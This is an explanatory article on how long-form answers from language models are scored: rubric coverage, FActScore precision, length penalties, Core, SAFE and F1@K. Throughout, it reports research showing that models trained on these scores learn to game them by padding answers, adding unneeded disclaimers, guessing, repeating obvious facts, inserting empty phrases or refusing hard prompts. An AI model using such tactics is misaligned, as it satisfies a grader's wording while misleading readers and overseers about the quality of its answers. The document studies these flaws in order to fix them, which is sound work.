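# Precision and length penalties in the scoring of long-form answers

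## How counting items rewards longer answers

Precision and length penalties are corrections to the scores that people and language models give to long answers. A program can't check a long answer, such as a page of medical advice or a summary of research, against a single correct result. Graders therefore often work from a list of things that a good answer should contain and count how many of them appear. The count rises when an answer becomes more complete, but it also rises when the writer adds extra material in the hope that some of it is on the list. The corrections are meant to reduce the benefit of adding material this way. Some measure the share of an answer's statements that evidence supports, some deduct points for specific faults, and some deduct points for length.

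The problem matters more now that developers use these counts to train models as well as test them. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, cite technical reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as signs that developers increasingly use rubric-like criteria in production training. They also list "verbosity exploitation", long answers of little substance written to look complete, as one way a model can satisfy the wording of such criteria without serving their purpose.

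### From a rubric to a reward

A criterion is one statement about an answer that a grader marks as met or not met, usually with points attached. A rubric is the list of criteria for one prompt. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) includes a rubric for a medical prompt in which a user who has been in a car accident asks what could be causing neck and abdominal pain. The rubric has 32 criteria worth a total of 233 points. An answer earns 10 points if it lists concrete urgent warning signs, 9 if it avoids stating a single certain diagnosis, and 8 if it states explicitly that the pains followed a car accident, which the user already mentioned.

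The grader is usually another language model. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), it receives the user's prompt, the answer and the whole rubric in one call, and returns a short explanation and a true or false for each criterion. An answer must satisfy every part of a criterion, but it doesn't have to include every example the criterion lists. If the criterion asks for practical ways to save electricity "such as" lower thermostat settings, LED bulbs and unplugged devices, an answer that mentions only LED bulbs meets it.

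The marks then go into a weighted average. If criterion k has weight wₖ, and sₖ is 1 when the grader marks it as met and 0 otherwise, then

coverage = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

or, in words, the weight of the met criteria divided by the total weight. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the training reward in exactly this form. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, call the same quantity "rubric recall", after the measure in information retrieval that tells how much of the wanted material a search found and ignores whatever else came back with it.

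In reinforcement learning, this number becomes the reward. The model writes several answers to the same prompt (16 in the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues), and the grader scores each one. An algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares each score with the others in the group and adjusts the model to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. After thousands of prompts, the model regularly produces the features that tended to set high-scoring answers apart.

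The model does not see the rubric while it writes. Mahmoud and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open model. Before any training, its coverage on medical prompts was about 0.25 when it had only the question and about 0.75 when the researchers put the criteria into its instructions. So the model could write most of the missing content, but it had not been told that a grader would look for it. Such a model can raise its score by learning what good answers contain or by guessing widely. The guessing is called coverage gaming here, and it means adding content because it may match a scored item, not because the reader needs it.

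### Whether to write a twenty-first sentence

For example, a model might write an answer of 20 sentences, each 100 characters long and making one claim, which is a short statement that can be checked separately. Evidence supports 16 of the 20 claims, and 10 of the sentences are both needed and correct. The rubric has 10 criteria worth 5 points each, and the answer meets 5 of them, so its coverage is 25/50, or 0.5. The model can stop here or add a 21st sentence.

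That choice depends on the probability p that a grader judges the new claim to be supported, and the probability q that the new sentence meets a criterion the answer has not yet met. The two can differ widely. In an answer about a blood-pressure drug, the remark that high blood pressure is common is almost certainly true but very unlikely to meet a new criterion, so p is near 1 and q is near 0. A half-remembered starting dose may well be wrong, but if a criterion requires only that the answer give a starting dose, q can be higher than p.

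If a sentence can meet at most one new criterion, a hit raises coverage by 5/50, from 0.5 to 0.6, and a miss leaves it at 0.5. The expected coverage after adding the sentence is 0.5 + 0.1q, which does not depend on p.

Suppose a hit adds g to the score, a miss subtracts l, and an extra sentence has probability q of being a hit. Adding the sentence raises the expected score when qg > (1 − q)l, or equivalently when q > l/(g + l). This threshold is called the break-even probability. Under pure coverage, l is zero, so the break-even probability is also zero and any chance of a hit is enough to raise the expected score. If a hit added 0.10, even a penalty of 0.02 for a miss would raise the threshold to 0.02/0.12, about 17%, and adding a sentence with a 10% chance of a hit would lower the expected score.

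Nothing in the coverage formula makes the model stop before it has met all ten criteria. As the answer meets more criteria, q falls because fewer remain, but it stays above zero. Ten more sentences with a 5% chance each will meet half a criterion on average, and they make a 20-sentence answer 50% longer. GRPO itself adds no penalty for sentences that meet no criteria, so an answer whose 21st sentence earned nothing gets the same reward as one that stopped at 20.

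An unneeded or false sentence lowers the score only if a criterion names the fault. Rubrics do contain such criteria. But suppose that one of the ten criteria in the example required the answer to make no incorrect statement. With four unsupported claims out of twenty, the answer has quite possibly lost those 5 points already, in which case another false claim would not lower its score further.

All this follows from the formula, but a real grader might behave differently. It could, for instance, mark an answer down for clutter without being told to. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested this by making one kind of edit at a time to an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how a summed rubric reward changed on a scale of 0 to 100. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by 1.1 points, which gives an idea of the noise. Naming a concrete item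 without discussing it added 7.3 points. Recommending a risky test that the patient did not need raised the reward by 0.3 points, and deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by 0.9, both smaller changes than rewording produced.

Adding substantial unrequested material raised the reward by 22.7 points in medicine, and by between 10.8 and 18.9 in science, dialogue and writing. Naming an item without elaborating raised the reward less reliably. In science it produced no measurable gain, and 195 of the 300 edits left the reward unchanged, because science criteria tend to require a derivation rather than a mention. The value of q therefore depends heavily on how the criteria are worded. The penalty for a miss was close to zero wherever the researchers measured it.

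### What training on coverage did to a model

An experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues shows most clearly where this incentive can lead. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 12,519 medical prompts in some runs and 19,806 science prompts in others, all from RubricHub, a public collection of prompts with machine-written rubrics. Their reward formula allows negative weights, but every weight in their data was positive, so they optimized coverage as defined above. In each domain, they did one run with a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B. The strong grader agreed with a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on about 92% of criterion marks.

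Comparing the two graders helps separate grading mistakes from flaws in the rubric. A careless grader gives credit for criteria that an answer has not met, which raises q without improving the answer. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader in medicine, all three panel models rejected 39% of the newly earned credit early in training and 65% late in training. With GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Because GPT-OSS-120B applied the rubric fairly well, damage in its run is hard to blame on grading mistakes alone, so that run tests the rubric itself.

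Training raised total satisfaction of the rubric's criteria, weighted by points, from 29.2% to 42.7%. The researchers then had the three panel models compare answers from before and after training, once with the rubric and once without it. With the rubric, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. (The counts in the paper's cross-table, which leaves out ties, give about 86% and 82%, but the discrepancy does not affect the conclusion.) On 304 of the 432 prompts in that table, the judges preferred the trained model with the rubric and the untrained model without it.

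The judges who worked without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness, which is roughly what coverage measures, rose by 1.07 points. Conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85.

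The rubrics fit this pattern. Mahmoud and colleagues used a language model to sort 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts and found that 90.2% of the weight lay on presence-based criteria, which an answer meets by containing something. Absence-based criteria, which require an answer to be free of errors or some unwanted content, had 8.6%. During training, the model's satisfaction of presence-based criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its satisfaction of absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest single gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, came on safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which are among the easiest sentences to add to any medical answer. Satisfaction of criteria that demand a specific factual assertion, which carry nearly half of all the weight, improved by only 12.5 percentage points.

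Meanwhile the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The untrained model's answers were thus about as long as the 2,000-character answer in the example. The rubrics had about 26 criteria each, so a gain of 13.5 percentage points is about three and a half criteria if all are weighted equally. The model wrote roughly 3,700 extra characters, or a little over 1,000 per additional criterion. If a sentence is 100 characters long, just under one in ten added sentences met a new criterion. This estimate is crude because the trained model also rewrote what it would have said before. Still, it suggests that under a score with a break-even probability much above 10%, the typical added sentence would have lowered the expected score.

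Some of the added claims were wrong. The researchers compared answers to the same prompt at different stages of training and found that answers that met more presence-based criteria tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and, more weakly, more incorrect claims (0.20). The error rate, the share of claims that were wrong, had almost no correlation with meeting these criteria (−0.01). This suggests that answers that met more criteria contained more mistakes mainly because they made more claims. A penalty based only on the error rate might therefore not have increased much.

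### How far the evidence goes

These correlations do not establish that presence-heavy rubrics caused the decline, and Mahmoud and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They did not retrain with a different balance of criteria, and they trained each configuration only once. All the judges were models. The researchers compared the panel with medical and science experts on single criteria, where agreement was about 80 out of 100 (macro-F1), but not on the choice between two whole answers.

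The instructions to the judges without a rubric are also slanted, because they require a response that lists many items and gets several wrong to score below a shorter, fully accurate one. That standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it is close to the result the experiment was designed to detect, and it may account for some of the 78.4%. The pattern was milder on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more balanced rubrics, where the overall rating fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02.

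Later work makes a chance result unlikely, at least in medicine. Ryu and colleagues trained the same model on the same medical data with plain coverage as the reward, and its answers grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters. A judge preferred them to the untrained model's answers in only 3.1% of comparisons. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports training a different model, Qwen3-4B, three times. Its coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, while its score on physician-written criteria not used in training fell from 54.1 to 26.0. This reversal did not occur in every domain. Two judges who saw no rubric preferred the trained model in dialogue, and almost always preferred it in creative and practical writing.

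The two teams disagree about the cause. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect criteria missing from the rubric, especially penalties for error and bloat. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* puts more of the blame on scoring each criterion separately. The researchers kept the wording of the medical criteria but sorted them into groups, and gave credit for a group only when the answer met every criterion in it. The physician-criteria score rose from 26.0 to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. In the example, grouping still leaves misses unpenalized but removes most of the gain from an isolated hit. The explanations are compatible, since either penalizing misses or giving less credit for isolated hits would make the 21st sentence less attractive, and grouping alone left two thirds of the loss in place.

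The same researchers also tried halving the maximum response length as a remedy. This made the answers 42% shorter, and the physician-criteria score barely changed, from 26.0 to 27.1. Under a cap, each sentence takes up room that another could have used. But a model trained on coverage fills that room with whatever earns the most points per character, which may not be what the patient needs to know.

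## Scoring the share of claims that are supported

The most direct way to penalize false claims is to check every claim in the answer and report the share that evidence supports, called the answer's precision. If evidence supports S of the answer's T claims, its precision is S/T. The example answer, with 16 supported claims out of 20, has a precision of 0.8.

### How FActScore works

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used measure of precision in long answers. The researchers asked language models for biographies of 183 people because biographies consist mostly of checkable statements and Wikipedia covers their subjects reasonably well.

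The method first cuts the answer into sentences and has a language model break each sentence into claims. A sentence listing the shows in which Ylona Garcia has appeared, for example, becomes "She has appeared in ASAP", "ASAP is a TV show" and so on. Whole sentences are too coarse to score because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

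Next, a search program retrieves the Wikipedia passages most relevant to each claim. The original software retrieves five per claim, according to *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025), which describes a version that runs on open models. A second language model then reads the passages, the claim, and the question "True or False?" The score for the long-form answer is the number of claims judged true divided by the total number of claims, or S/T. Every claim has equal weight, whether it gives a birthplace or the reason the person is famous.

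A claim can be true even if the source used to check it does not support it. Min and colleagues took 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia did not support, searched the wider web for them, and found that three were correct.

The grader also makes mistakes. Human annotators, who cost about $4 per biography, gave ChatGPT's biographies a score of 58.3%. ChatGPT, grading them with retrieved passages, gave them 65.1%, mainly because it accepted claims that the evidence did not support. Lage and Ostermann used open graders to rescore the published biographies written by ten models. GPT-4's score fell from 73.1% to 50.1%, but the ranking of the ten models did not change. A FActScore is therefore more useful for comparing models under one grader than as an absolute measure of accuracy.

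In the 2023 human evaluation, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. Those systems are long out of date, but developers still use the formula.

### When a further claim pays

Suppose the model adds one claim that the grader will accept with probability p. The expected number of supported claims becomes S + p, and the number of all claims becomes T + 1. Expected precision rises when

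(S + p)/(T + 1) > S/T, which simplifies to p > S/T.

Adding a claim therefore raises the expected score only if its probability of being supported is higher than the answer's current precision. In the example, a supported 21st claim raises the score from 0.8 to 17/21, or 0.810, and an unsupported one lowers it to 16/21, or 0.762. The loss is four times the gain, so the claim needs at least an 80% chance of being supported to avoid lowering the expected score.

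Expected precision does not depend on q, the probability of meeting a new criterion, just as expected coverage did not depend on p. Adding a half-remembered starting dose with a p of 0.5 lowers expected precision to 0.786, even if the patient asked about the dose. Adding the remark that high blood pressure is common raises it to about 0.81, even if the patient already knows this.

The same rule applies to deleting claims. Suppose that 12 of the 20 claims each have a 95% chance of support and the other eight each have a 57.5% chance, which gives the expected total of 16. Deleting the eight raises expected precision from 0.8 to 0.95. The threshold also rises to 0.95, so if the remaining claims were not all equally certain, deleting the weakest would raise expected precision further. This continues until the answer contains only its most certain claim, or a few that are equally certain.

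Min and colleagues did not train a model on the score, but their data show how it would favor short answers. In all three systems, later claims in a biography were supported less often than earlier ones, so cutting off the end would usually have raised the score. The effect also appears in the rankings that Min (2023) published with the software, where Alpaca 65B scored 55.6% with 17 claims per biography and Vicuna 13B scored 46.6% with 51. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 10 supported claims per biography for Alpaca and 24 for Vicuna. Alpaca ranks higher because a smaller share of its claims are unsupported, but a reader would see fewer errors and also learn less than half as much from it.

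Whether that is a fault depends on how the answer will be used. A reader who can't check anything may well prefer ten reliable claims to 24 reliable claims mixed with 27 unreliable ones. But precision scores the ten claims higher whatever the reader needs. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the number of claims alongside precision.

### The penalty for few claims

A later release of the FActScore software added a penalty for very short answers. The release notes, reproduced by Safety CLI, a software-security service, compare it to the one in BLEU, an older score for machine translation. BLEU multiplies the score of a translation that is too short by e^(1 − r/c), where c is its length and r the length of a reference translation. Carried over to claims, with γ as the minimum number, this gives

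score = (S/T) × e^(1 − γ/T) if T is below γ, and S/T otherwise.

The default γ is 10 claims, which Min equates with about two sentences of a biography. An answer with five claims, all supported, scores 0.37 instead of 1. With nine supported claims it scores 0.895, and with ten there is no penalty.

With the penalty, the break-even probability is zero up to the tenth claim, as it is under coverage, and jumps back to S/T from the eleventh on. For example, adding a tenth claim that is certainly false to the answer with nine supported claims lowers precision from 1 to 0.9 but raises the multiplier from 0.895 to 1, so the score rises slightly, from 0.895 to 0.9. A false claim raises the score at every length below ten, provided the answer has at least one supported claim, because the multiplier grows faster than the false claim dilutes the precision.

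The example answer has 20 claims, so the penalty does not affect its score. The highest-scoring answer now contains the ten surest claims instead of the single surest one. According to Min's documentation, the penalty usually leaves the ranking of systems unchanged, which is plausible for models not trained on the score. A model trained on the score could learn to write only ten safe claims.

### What a refusal costs

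The published score for a model is its average precision over the prompts it answers. Refusals are excluded, so a model can also avoid difficult claims by refusing to answer. ChatGPT's precision was about 80% for the most widely known people and 16% for the most obscure. A model with those figures would score 48% if it answered one prompt of each kind, but 80% if it refused the one about the obscure person. In the human evaluation, ChatGPT refused 14.2% of prompts and InstructGPT only 0.5%, so part of the gap between their scores may come from refusals rather than better knowledge.

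The software separately reports the share of prompts answered. By default, it doesn't detect refusals automatically, so an apology goes through claim extraction like any other answer and counts as a refusal only if the extractor finds no claims in it. With the generic detector switched on, an answer counts as a refusal if it begins with "I'm sorry" or contains "provide more". This test is unreliable outside biographies. For example, a full medical answer mentioning that a blood test could "provide more" information would be left out of the average.

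### Padding with obvious facts

The model can raise its precision by adding obvious claims instead of leaving out doubtful ones. If the example answer gains ten claims that the grader is sure to accept, its precision rises from 16/20, or 0.8, to 26/30, or 0.87. With 20 such claims it reaches 36/40, or 0.9, but the answer still contains the four unsupported claims, and the reader has twice as many claims to read.

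Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, tested how far this can go. They produced two kinds of poor biographies. One was full of obvious statements. The other repeated an easy fact in different words and, where the model was unsure, listed alternatives so that one of them would be right. They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct to write this way, along with GPT-2, a small model from 2019 with little factual knowledge.

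The researchers also propose a remedy called Core, which selects claims after extraction and before verification. It starts with a list of truisms, which are statements true of almost anyone in the domain, such as that the person exists or is famous. A model estimates the probability of each extracted claim given each truism, and the claim's weight is the negative logarithm of the highest of these probabilities. Using natural logarithms, a claim whose highest probability is 0.9 weighs about 0.1, and one whose highest probability is 0.01 weighs about 4.6.

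Core then picks the set of claims with the largest total weight in which no claim implies another, so ten paraphrases of "he is a footballer" leave at most one claim to check. A minimum share of the claims must follow from the sentences they came from, in case the extractor invented something. In the experiments, the program also excluded claims that follow from the truisms. The selection also deals with guessing. If an answer states that a coin landed both heads and tails, ordinary extraction can produce one true claim and one false one, for a score of 50%. Core keeps the combined claim, which is false, so the score is zero.

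The results for biographies were as follows:

| Text | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary biographies | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetition | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetition | 35.4% | 5.4% |

Without Core, GPT-2 scores 28 points higher than the ordinary biographies of a far more capable model, but only when it states obvious facts. Repetition works less well for GPT-2, probably because, as Jiang and colleagues suggest, a model has to know at least one true thing about a person before it can repeat it.

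A second experiment came closer to the padding in the example. The researchers took ordinary biographies, falsified about half of the supported claims, and appended sentences from the fine-tuned models. With enough padding, the damaged biographies got a higher FActScore than the originals, but they never scored higher when Core was used.

Core should be treated with caution because the tests used the two kinds of text it was designed to catch, and no one trained a model to exploit it. The researchers had no human ratings of the padded texts for comparison, and they do not claim that Core stops every form of manipulation. Core also changed scores for ordinary text. On medical questions, the score of Mistral's normal answers fell from 83.4% to 71.3%.

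Core also keeps the incentive to say little, because it changes which claims count but still scores the proportion that are supported. If all 20 original claims in the example are informative and distinct, Core lowers the padded answer's score from 0.87 back to 0.8. Adding a new informative claim then raises the expected score only if the claim has a better than 80% chance of being supported. An answer with a single informative claim that is certain to be supported still gets full marks.

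### Sentences that state nothing

Adding obvious facts raises the score because of the formula, so it would work even with a perfect grader. Some graders also give credit for words that state no fact. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, looked for phrases that were unusually common in the summaries these graders scored highest. They chose "the document discusses" and added a second phrase saying that the summary agrees with the document.

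Four of the six automatic graders they tested scored these phrases on their own more than 0.2 higher than real summaries, on a scale from 0 to 1. Appending the phrases to a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its factual errors did. In one example, which the researchers say they picked for effect, such an addition raised the score of a sentence about the PlayStation 4's release date from 0.33 to 0.76.

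These graders compare a whole summary with its source, so the result does not carry over directly to FActScore. In a claim-by-claim method, an empty phrase can help only if the extractor turns it into a claim and the grader marks that claim as supported. The four graders that were easy to fool were smaller models built or trained to check consistency. GPT-4o-mini was instead given instructions to judge the summary, and its scores barely changed. FActScore's standard grader also works from instructions. The risk is greater if a developer replaces it with a small specialized model to save money, since a model trained against that grader would have many chances to find a phrase that works.

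When Ramprasad and Wallace gave GPT-4o-mini source documents altered to contradict well-known facts, it rated a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% for ordinary sources. It apparently relied in part on facts from its training. A familiar claim can therefore have a high p even when the passages do not contain it.

### True claims that make a false portrait

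FActScore checks each claim separately, so it can miss errors in how claims fit together. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a biography of Dick Hanley written by Llama-13b-chat. It combines the birth year of a swimmer of that name, 1936, with the death year of a man known for American football, 1970. The biography describes a man who never existed, but it scores 100% because Wikipedia supports every claim.

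To find out how common this is, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names, each shared by several people on Wikipedia. For each name, they gave models five retrieved passages, often about different people, and asked for a biography. Their corrected score, D-FActScore, groups the claims that a reader would take to be about the same person, matches each group to a single Wikipedia entry, and checks the claims against that entry alone.

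Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models both ways. Llama-13b-chat's score fell from 94.8% to 78.4% and Tulu-v2-13b's fell from 91.9% to 83.2%, which put Tulu ahead of Llama. Llama tended to copy sentences from the passages it received. Copying raises plain precision because a copied sentence is almost certain to be supported, whoever it is about. ChatGPT's score fell by only 6 points, mostly because it told the different people apart and wrote about each of them.

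An automatic version of D-FActScore produced the same order, but Llama's score fell only about half as far, from 95.3% to 86.4%. True claims can also be combined badly in ways that don't involve shared names. Chiang and Lee point out that a sentence can present one true fact as the cause of another when the two are unrelated. Neither score is designed to detect this error.

### Supported but irrelevant claims

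None of these checks tests whether a claim is relevant to the question. Min and colleagues therefore let annotators in their human evaluation label a claim "Irrelevant" as well as supported or not supported. When asked for a biography of John Estes, one model wrote a sentence about the actor William Estes, and the annotators marked every claim in it as irrelevant.

They also used the label for true claims that depend on a false one. One answer wrongly credited Ylona Garcia with a role in a TV show called *Maalaala Mo Kaya*. It is a TV show, but that information is useless if she was never in it. Without the label, such a sentence earns one supported claim for every unsupported one, so true details about a false claim can raise the answer's score.

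Irrelevant claims counted against a model in the human scores. In the published percentages, ChatGPT's total was 50.0% supported, 27.5% unsupported, 8.3% irrelevant and 14.2% refusals. Its reported score of 58.3% is 50.0 divided by 85.8, the sum of the first three. Counting irrelevant claims mattered most for PerplexityAI, which often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Leaving them out would have raised its score from 71.5% to about 85%.

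The automatic version's grader marks each claim only as true or false, with no label for irrelevant claims, so an irrelevant claim counts as supported if the retrieved passages confirm it.

SAFE, a method that Wei and colleagues published in 2024, adds a relevance check to the automatic process. After extracting a claim, a language model rewrites it to make sense on its own and then decides whether it is relevant to the question. The method discards irrelevant claims and checks the others with web searches instead of Wikipedia passages. Discarding a claim removes it from both S and T, so an irrelevant claim neither raises nor lowers the score. If the 21st sentence in the example is true but irrelevant, the score is 0.762 under the human rules for FActScore, 0.810 under the automatic version when the passages confirm the sentence, and 0.8 under SAFE.

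The check does little against obvious facts, which are usually on topic. The fact that someone plays football, for example, is relevant to a footballer's biography. When Jiang and colleagues used SAFE to score biographies written by Mistral, allowing up to three rounds of search per claim, the ordinary ones scored 61.7% and the ones full of obvious facts scored 84.8%.

VeriScore, which Song, Kim and Iyyer introduced in 2024, extracts only the claims that evidence could verify, reading each sentence together with its neighbors. FActScore treats every statement in an answer as verifiable, which is reasonable for biographies but not for most other answers, because they also contain opinions, suggestions and hypothetical cases. Leaving these out prevents a grader from marking a sensible recommendation as unsupported merely because no source states it as a fact.

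Counting only verifiable claims also means that much of a medical answer does not affect the score. An instruction to go to the emergency department tonight is advice, so it adds nothing to S or T, and the same is true of an instruction to stay at home. Precision stays at 0.8 whichever of the two is the 21st sentence. The restriction also does not reward a model for making more than the few claims it is most likely to get right, so both SAFE and VeriScore are normally reported as part of F1@K, which combines precision with a target number of supported claims.

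## F1 scores with a target number of claims

An answer that makes only one claim gets full marks for precision if that claim is certain to be true. Its score would be lower if the scoring also measured recall, the share of the wanted information that an answer contains. But nobody can list everything that a good answer to an open question should contain. Two competent doctors explaining high blood pressure, for example, would choose different facts. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls it infeasible to define the complete set of expected facts for this kind of writing.

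Wei and colleagues, who developed SAFE, got around the problem by replacing the list with a number. Their score, F1@K, uses a target K, which stands for the number of supported claims that a user would want from a good answer. Recall is S/K until the answer has K supported claims, and 1 from then on. The score is the harmonic mean of precision and this recall:

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

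An answer with no supported claims scores 0. The harmonic mean of precision and recall is closer to the lower of the two, so both must be high for an answer to score well. The example answer, with 16 supported claims out of 20, has a precision of 0.8. If K is 32, its recall is 0.5 and its F1@32 is 0.615. If K is 64, its recall is 0.25 and its F1@64 is 0.381. An answer with a single, supported claim has perfect precision but an F1@32 of only 0.06.

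The score does penalize very short answers in practice. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with each of five published methods. The model trained with one of them, FAITH, answered requests for biographies in about three words. Its precision of 0.374 was the highest in the comparison, but its answers contained only 0.4 supported claims on average. Its F1@20 was about 0.04, while all the other models scored above 0.3.

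### Guesses that raise the score

Below the target, recall is S/K, and the formula simplifies to

F1@K = 2S/(T + K).

Suppose the model adds one claim that the grader will accept with probability p. The expected score becomes 2(S + p)/(T + K + 1), which is higher than before when

p > S/(T + K).

This break-even probability is exactly half the current score. For the 21st claim in the example, the figures are as follows:

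| Score | 20 claims | 21st supported | 21st unsupported | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.800 | 0.810 | 0.762 | 0.80 |
| F1@64 | 0.381 | 0.400 | 0.376 | 0.19 |
| F1@32 | 0.615 | 0.642 | 0.604 | 0.31 |
| F1@20 | 0.800 | 0.829 | 0.780 | 0.40 |
| F1@16 | 0.889 | 0.895 | 0.865 | 0.80 |

Adding the half-remembered starting dose, which has a 50% chance of being right, lowers expected precision but raises the expected F1@32 from 0.615 to 0.623. Below the target, a claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is greater than S/(T + K). This threshold is always below one half, because the number of supported claims S is smaller than the target K and never larger than the total number of claims T. Any claim that is at least as likely to be true as false therefore raises the expected score, and so do many claims that are more likely to be false. The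 threshold is half the answer's current score, so it is lowest for the worst answers. If an answer scores 0.2, any claim with more than a 10% chance of support raises the expected score.

The effect accumulates as the model adds guesses. Suppose that K is 64, the answer has 16 supported claims out of 20, and the model can add unlimited guesses, each with a 25% chance of being supported. It needs 48 more supported claims to reach the target, which takes 192 guesses on average. The answer then has 64 supported claims out of 212. Its precision has fallen from 0.8 to 0.30, but its F1@64 has risen from 0.381 to 0.464. The score does not discourage this padding, though a length limit would stop most models well before they reached the target.

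By the same arithmetic, deleting the eight claims with a 57.5% chance of support lowers the expected F1@32 from 0.615 to 0.518, even though it raises expected precision.

When S reaches K, recall reaches its maximum of 1 and the score becomes 2S/(S + T), which rises and falls with precision alone. The break-even probability jumps to roughly S/T. In the last row of the table, the answer has just reached a target of 16, and a new claim needs an 80% chance of support to avoid lowering the expected score. If K is 32, adding a claim with a 50% chance of support raises the expected score of an answer with 31 supported claims out of 39 but lowers that of an answer with 32 out of 40.

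### Giving precision more weight

F1 treats precision and recall as equally important. The general form, F-beta, has a parameter β that sets the weight of recall:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Setting β to 1 gives F1, and lower values favor precision. Below the target, the score simplifies to (1 + β²)S/(β²K + T), and by the same steps as before a claim pays when

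p > S/(β²K + T).

When β is 0, the threshold is S/T, the same as for precision. As β grows, the threshold approaches zero, which is the threshold for coverage. Varying β can therefore give any threshold between those of the two scores. In the example where K is 32, a β of 2 gives a threshold of 0.11 and a β of 0.5 gives 0.57.

Below the target, β and K affect the threshold only through the product β²K, so halving β has the same effect on it as dividing K by four. But K also determines where recall stops rising. A developer who wants 32 supported claims without rewarding wild guesses could therefore keep K at 32 and lower β. This still doesn't guarantee a minimum standard for new claims, because the threshold also depends on the claims already in the answer. With β at 0.5 and K at 32, if three of an answer's ten claims are supported, adding any claim with more than about a 17% chance of support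 raises its expected score.

### How the target changes rankings

If K is so small that every answer has at least K supported claims, F1@K ranks answers by precision. If K is much larger than T, the score is close to 2S/K, so the ranking follows the number of supported claims, and unsupported claims barely lower the score. Values of K between these extremes give weight to both precision and the number of supported claims.

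The choice matters most when models write answers of very different lengths. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) scored 16 models on LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for detailed answers on 38 topics, with K at 32. A version of GPT-3.5 from November 2023 had the highest precision, 90.8%, but came 13th with an F1 of 64.7 out of 100, because its answers averaged only 10 sentences. Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a very small open model, had a precision of only 64.4% but reached an F1 of 70.3 because its answers averaged 22 sentences.

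These averages work out to about 18 supported and two unsupported claims per GPT-3.5 answer, and about 25 supported and 14 unsupported per Qwen answer. On these rough figures, with a target of 16 claims, GPT-3.5 would score about 0.95 and Qwen about 0.78. A reader would probably not prefer seven more correct facts if they came with twelve more errors, unless the reader planned to check everything. Song and colleagues themselves call it debatable whether longer answers should always be preferred.

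When answers have similar lengths, changing the target K affects models' scores much more than their ranking. Amatya and colleagues rescored one set of biographies with targets of 5, 14, 20, 23 and 29. The untrained model's score fell from 0.442 to 0.331, but the ranking of the six models stayed the same. On general factual prompts, with targets from 7 to 24, only two nearly tied models changed order.

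Small differences between models are more sensitive to the choice of K. Apart from an artifact of FAITH's one-word answers, the study found only one statistically significant improvement over the untrained model, a gain of 0.017 in biography F1@20 after a filter removed irrelevant claims. When the researchers raised K from 20 to 23, the gain was no longer significant. A developer who compares training methods by F1@K should therefore check that a small gain holds at other reasonable targets.

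### One target for questions of different breadth

A fixed K sets the same target number of claims for every question, though some questions need one fact and others need fifty. With K at 32, an answer that fully covers a narrow medical question in eight correct claims scores 16/40, or 0.4. The model can raise that score only by adding claims about things the patient did not ask about.

Setting a separate K for each type of prompt reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Song and colleagues set K to only 4 for FreshQA, whose questions mostly need short answers. Even so, a single correct claim gets 2/(1 + 4), or 0.4. The June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 averaged 1.7 sentences on FreshQA with a precision of 68.4% and scored 44.9. Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat scored nearly the same, 43.9, with an average of 7.1 sentences and a precision of 35.9%, which means almost two thirds of its claims lacked support.

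A model that has run out of relevant facts can add obvious claims to get closer to the target number. Adding ten to the example answer raises its precision only from 0.8 to 0.87, but raises its F1@32 from 0.615 to 0.839. Adding sixteen reaches the target and raises F1@32 to 0.941. Padding raises F1@32 more than precision because each obvious claim also counts toward recall.

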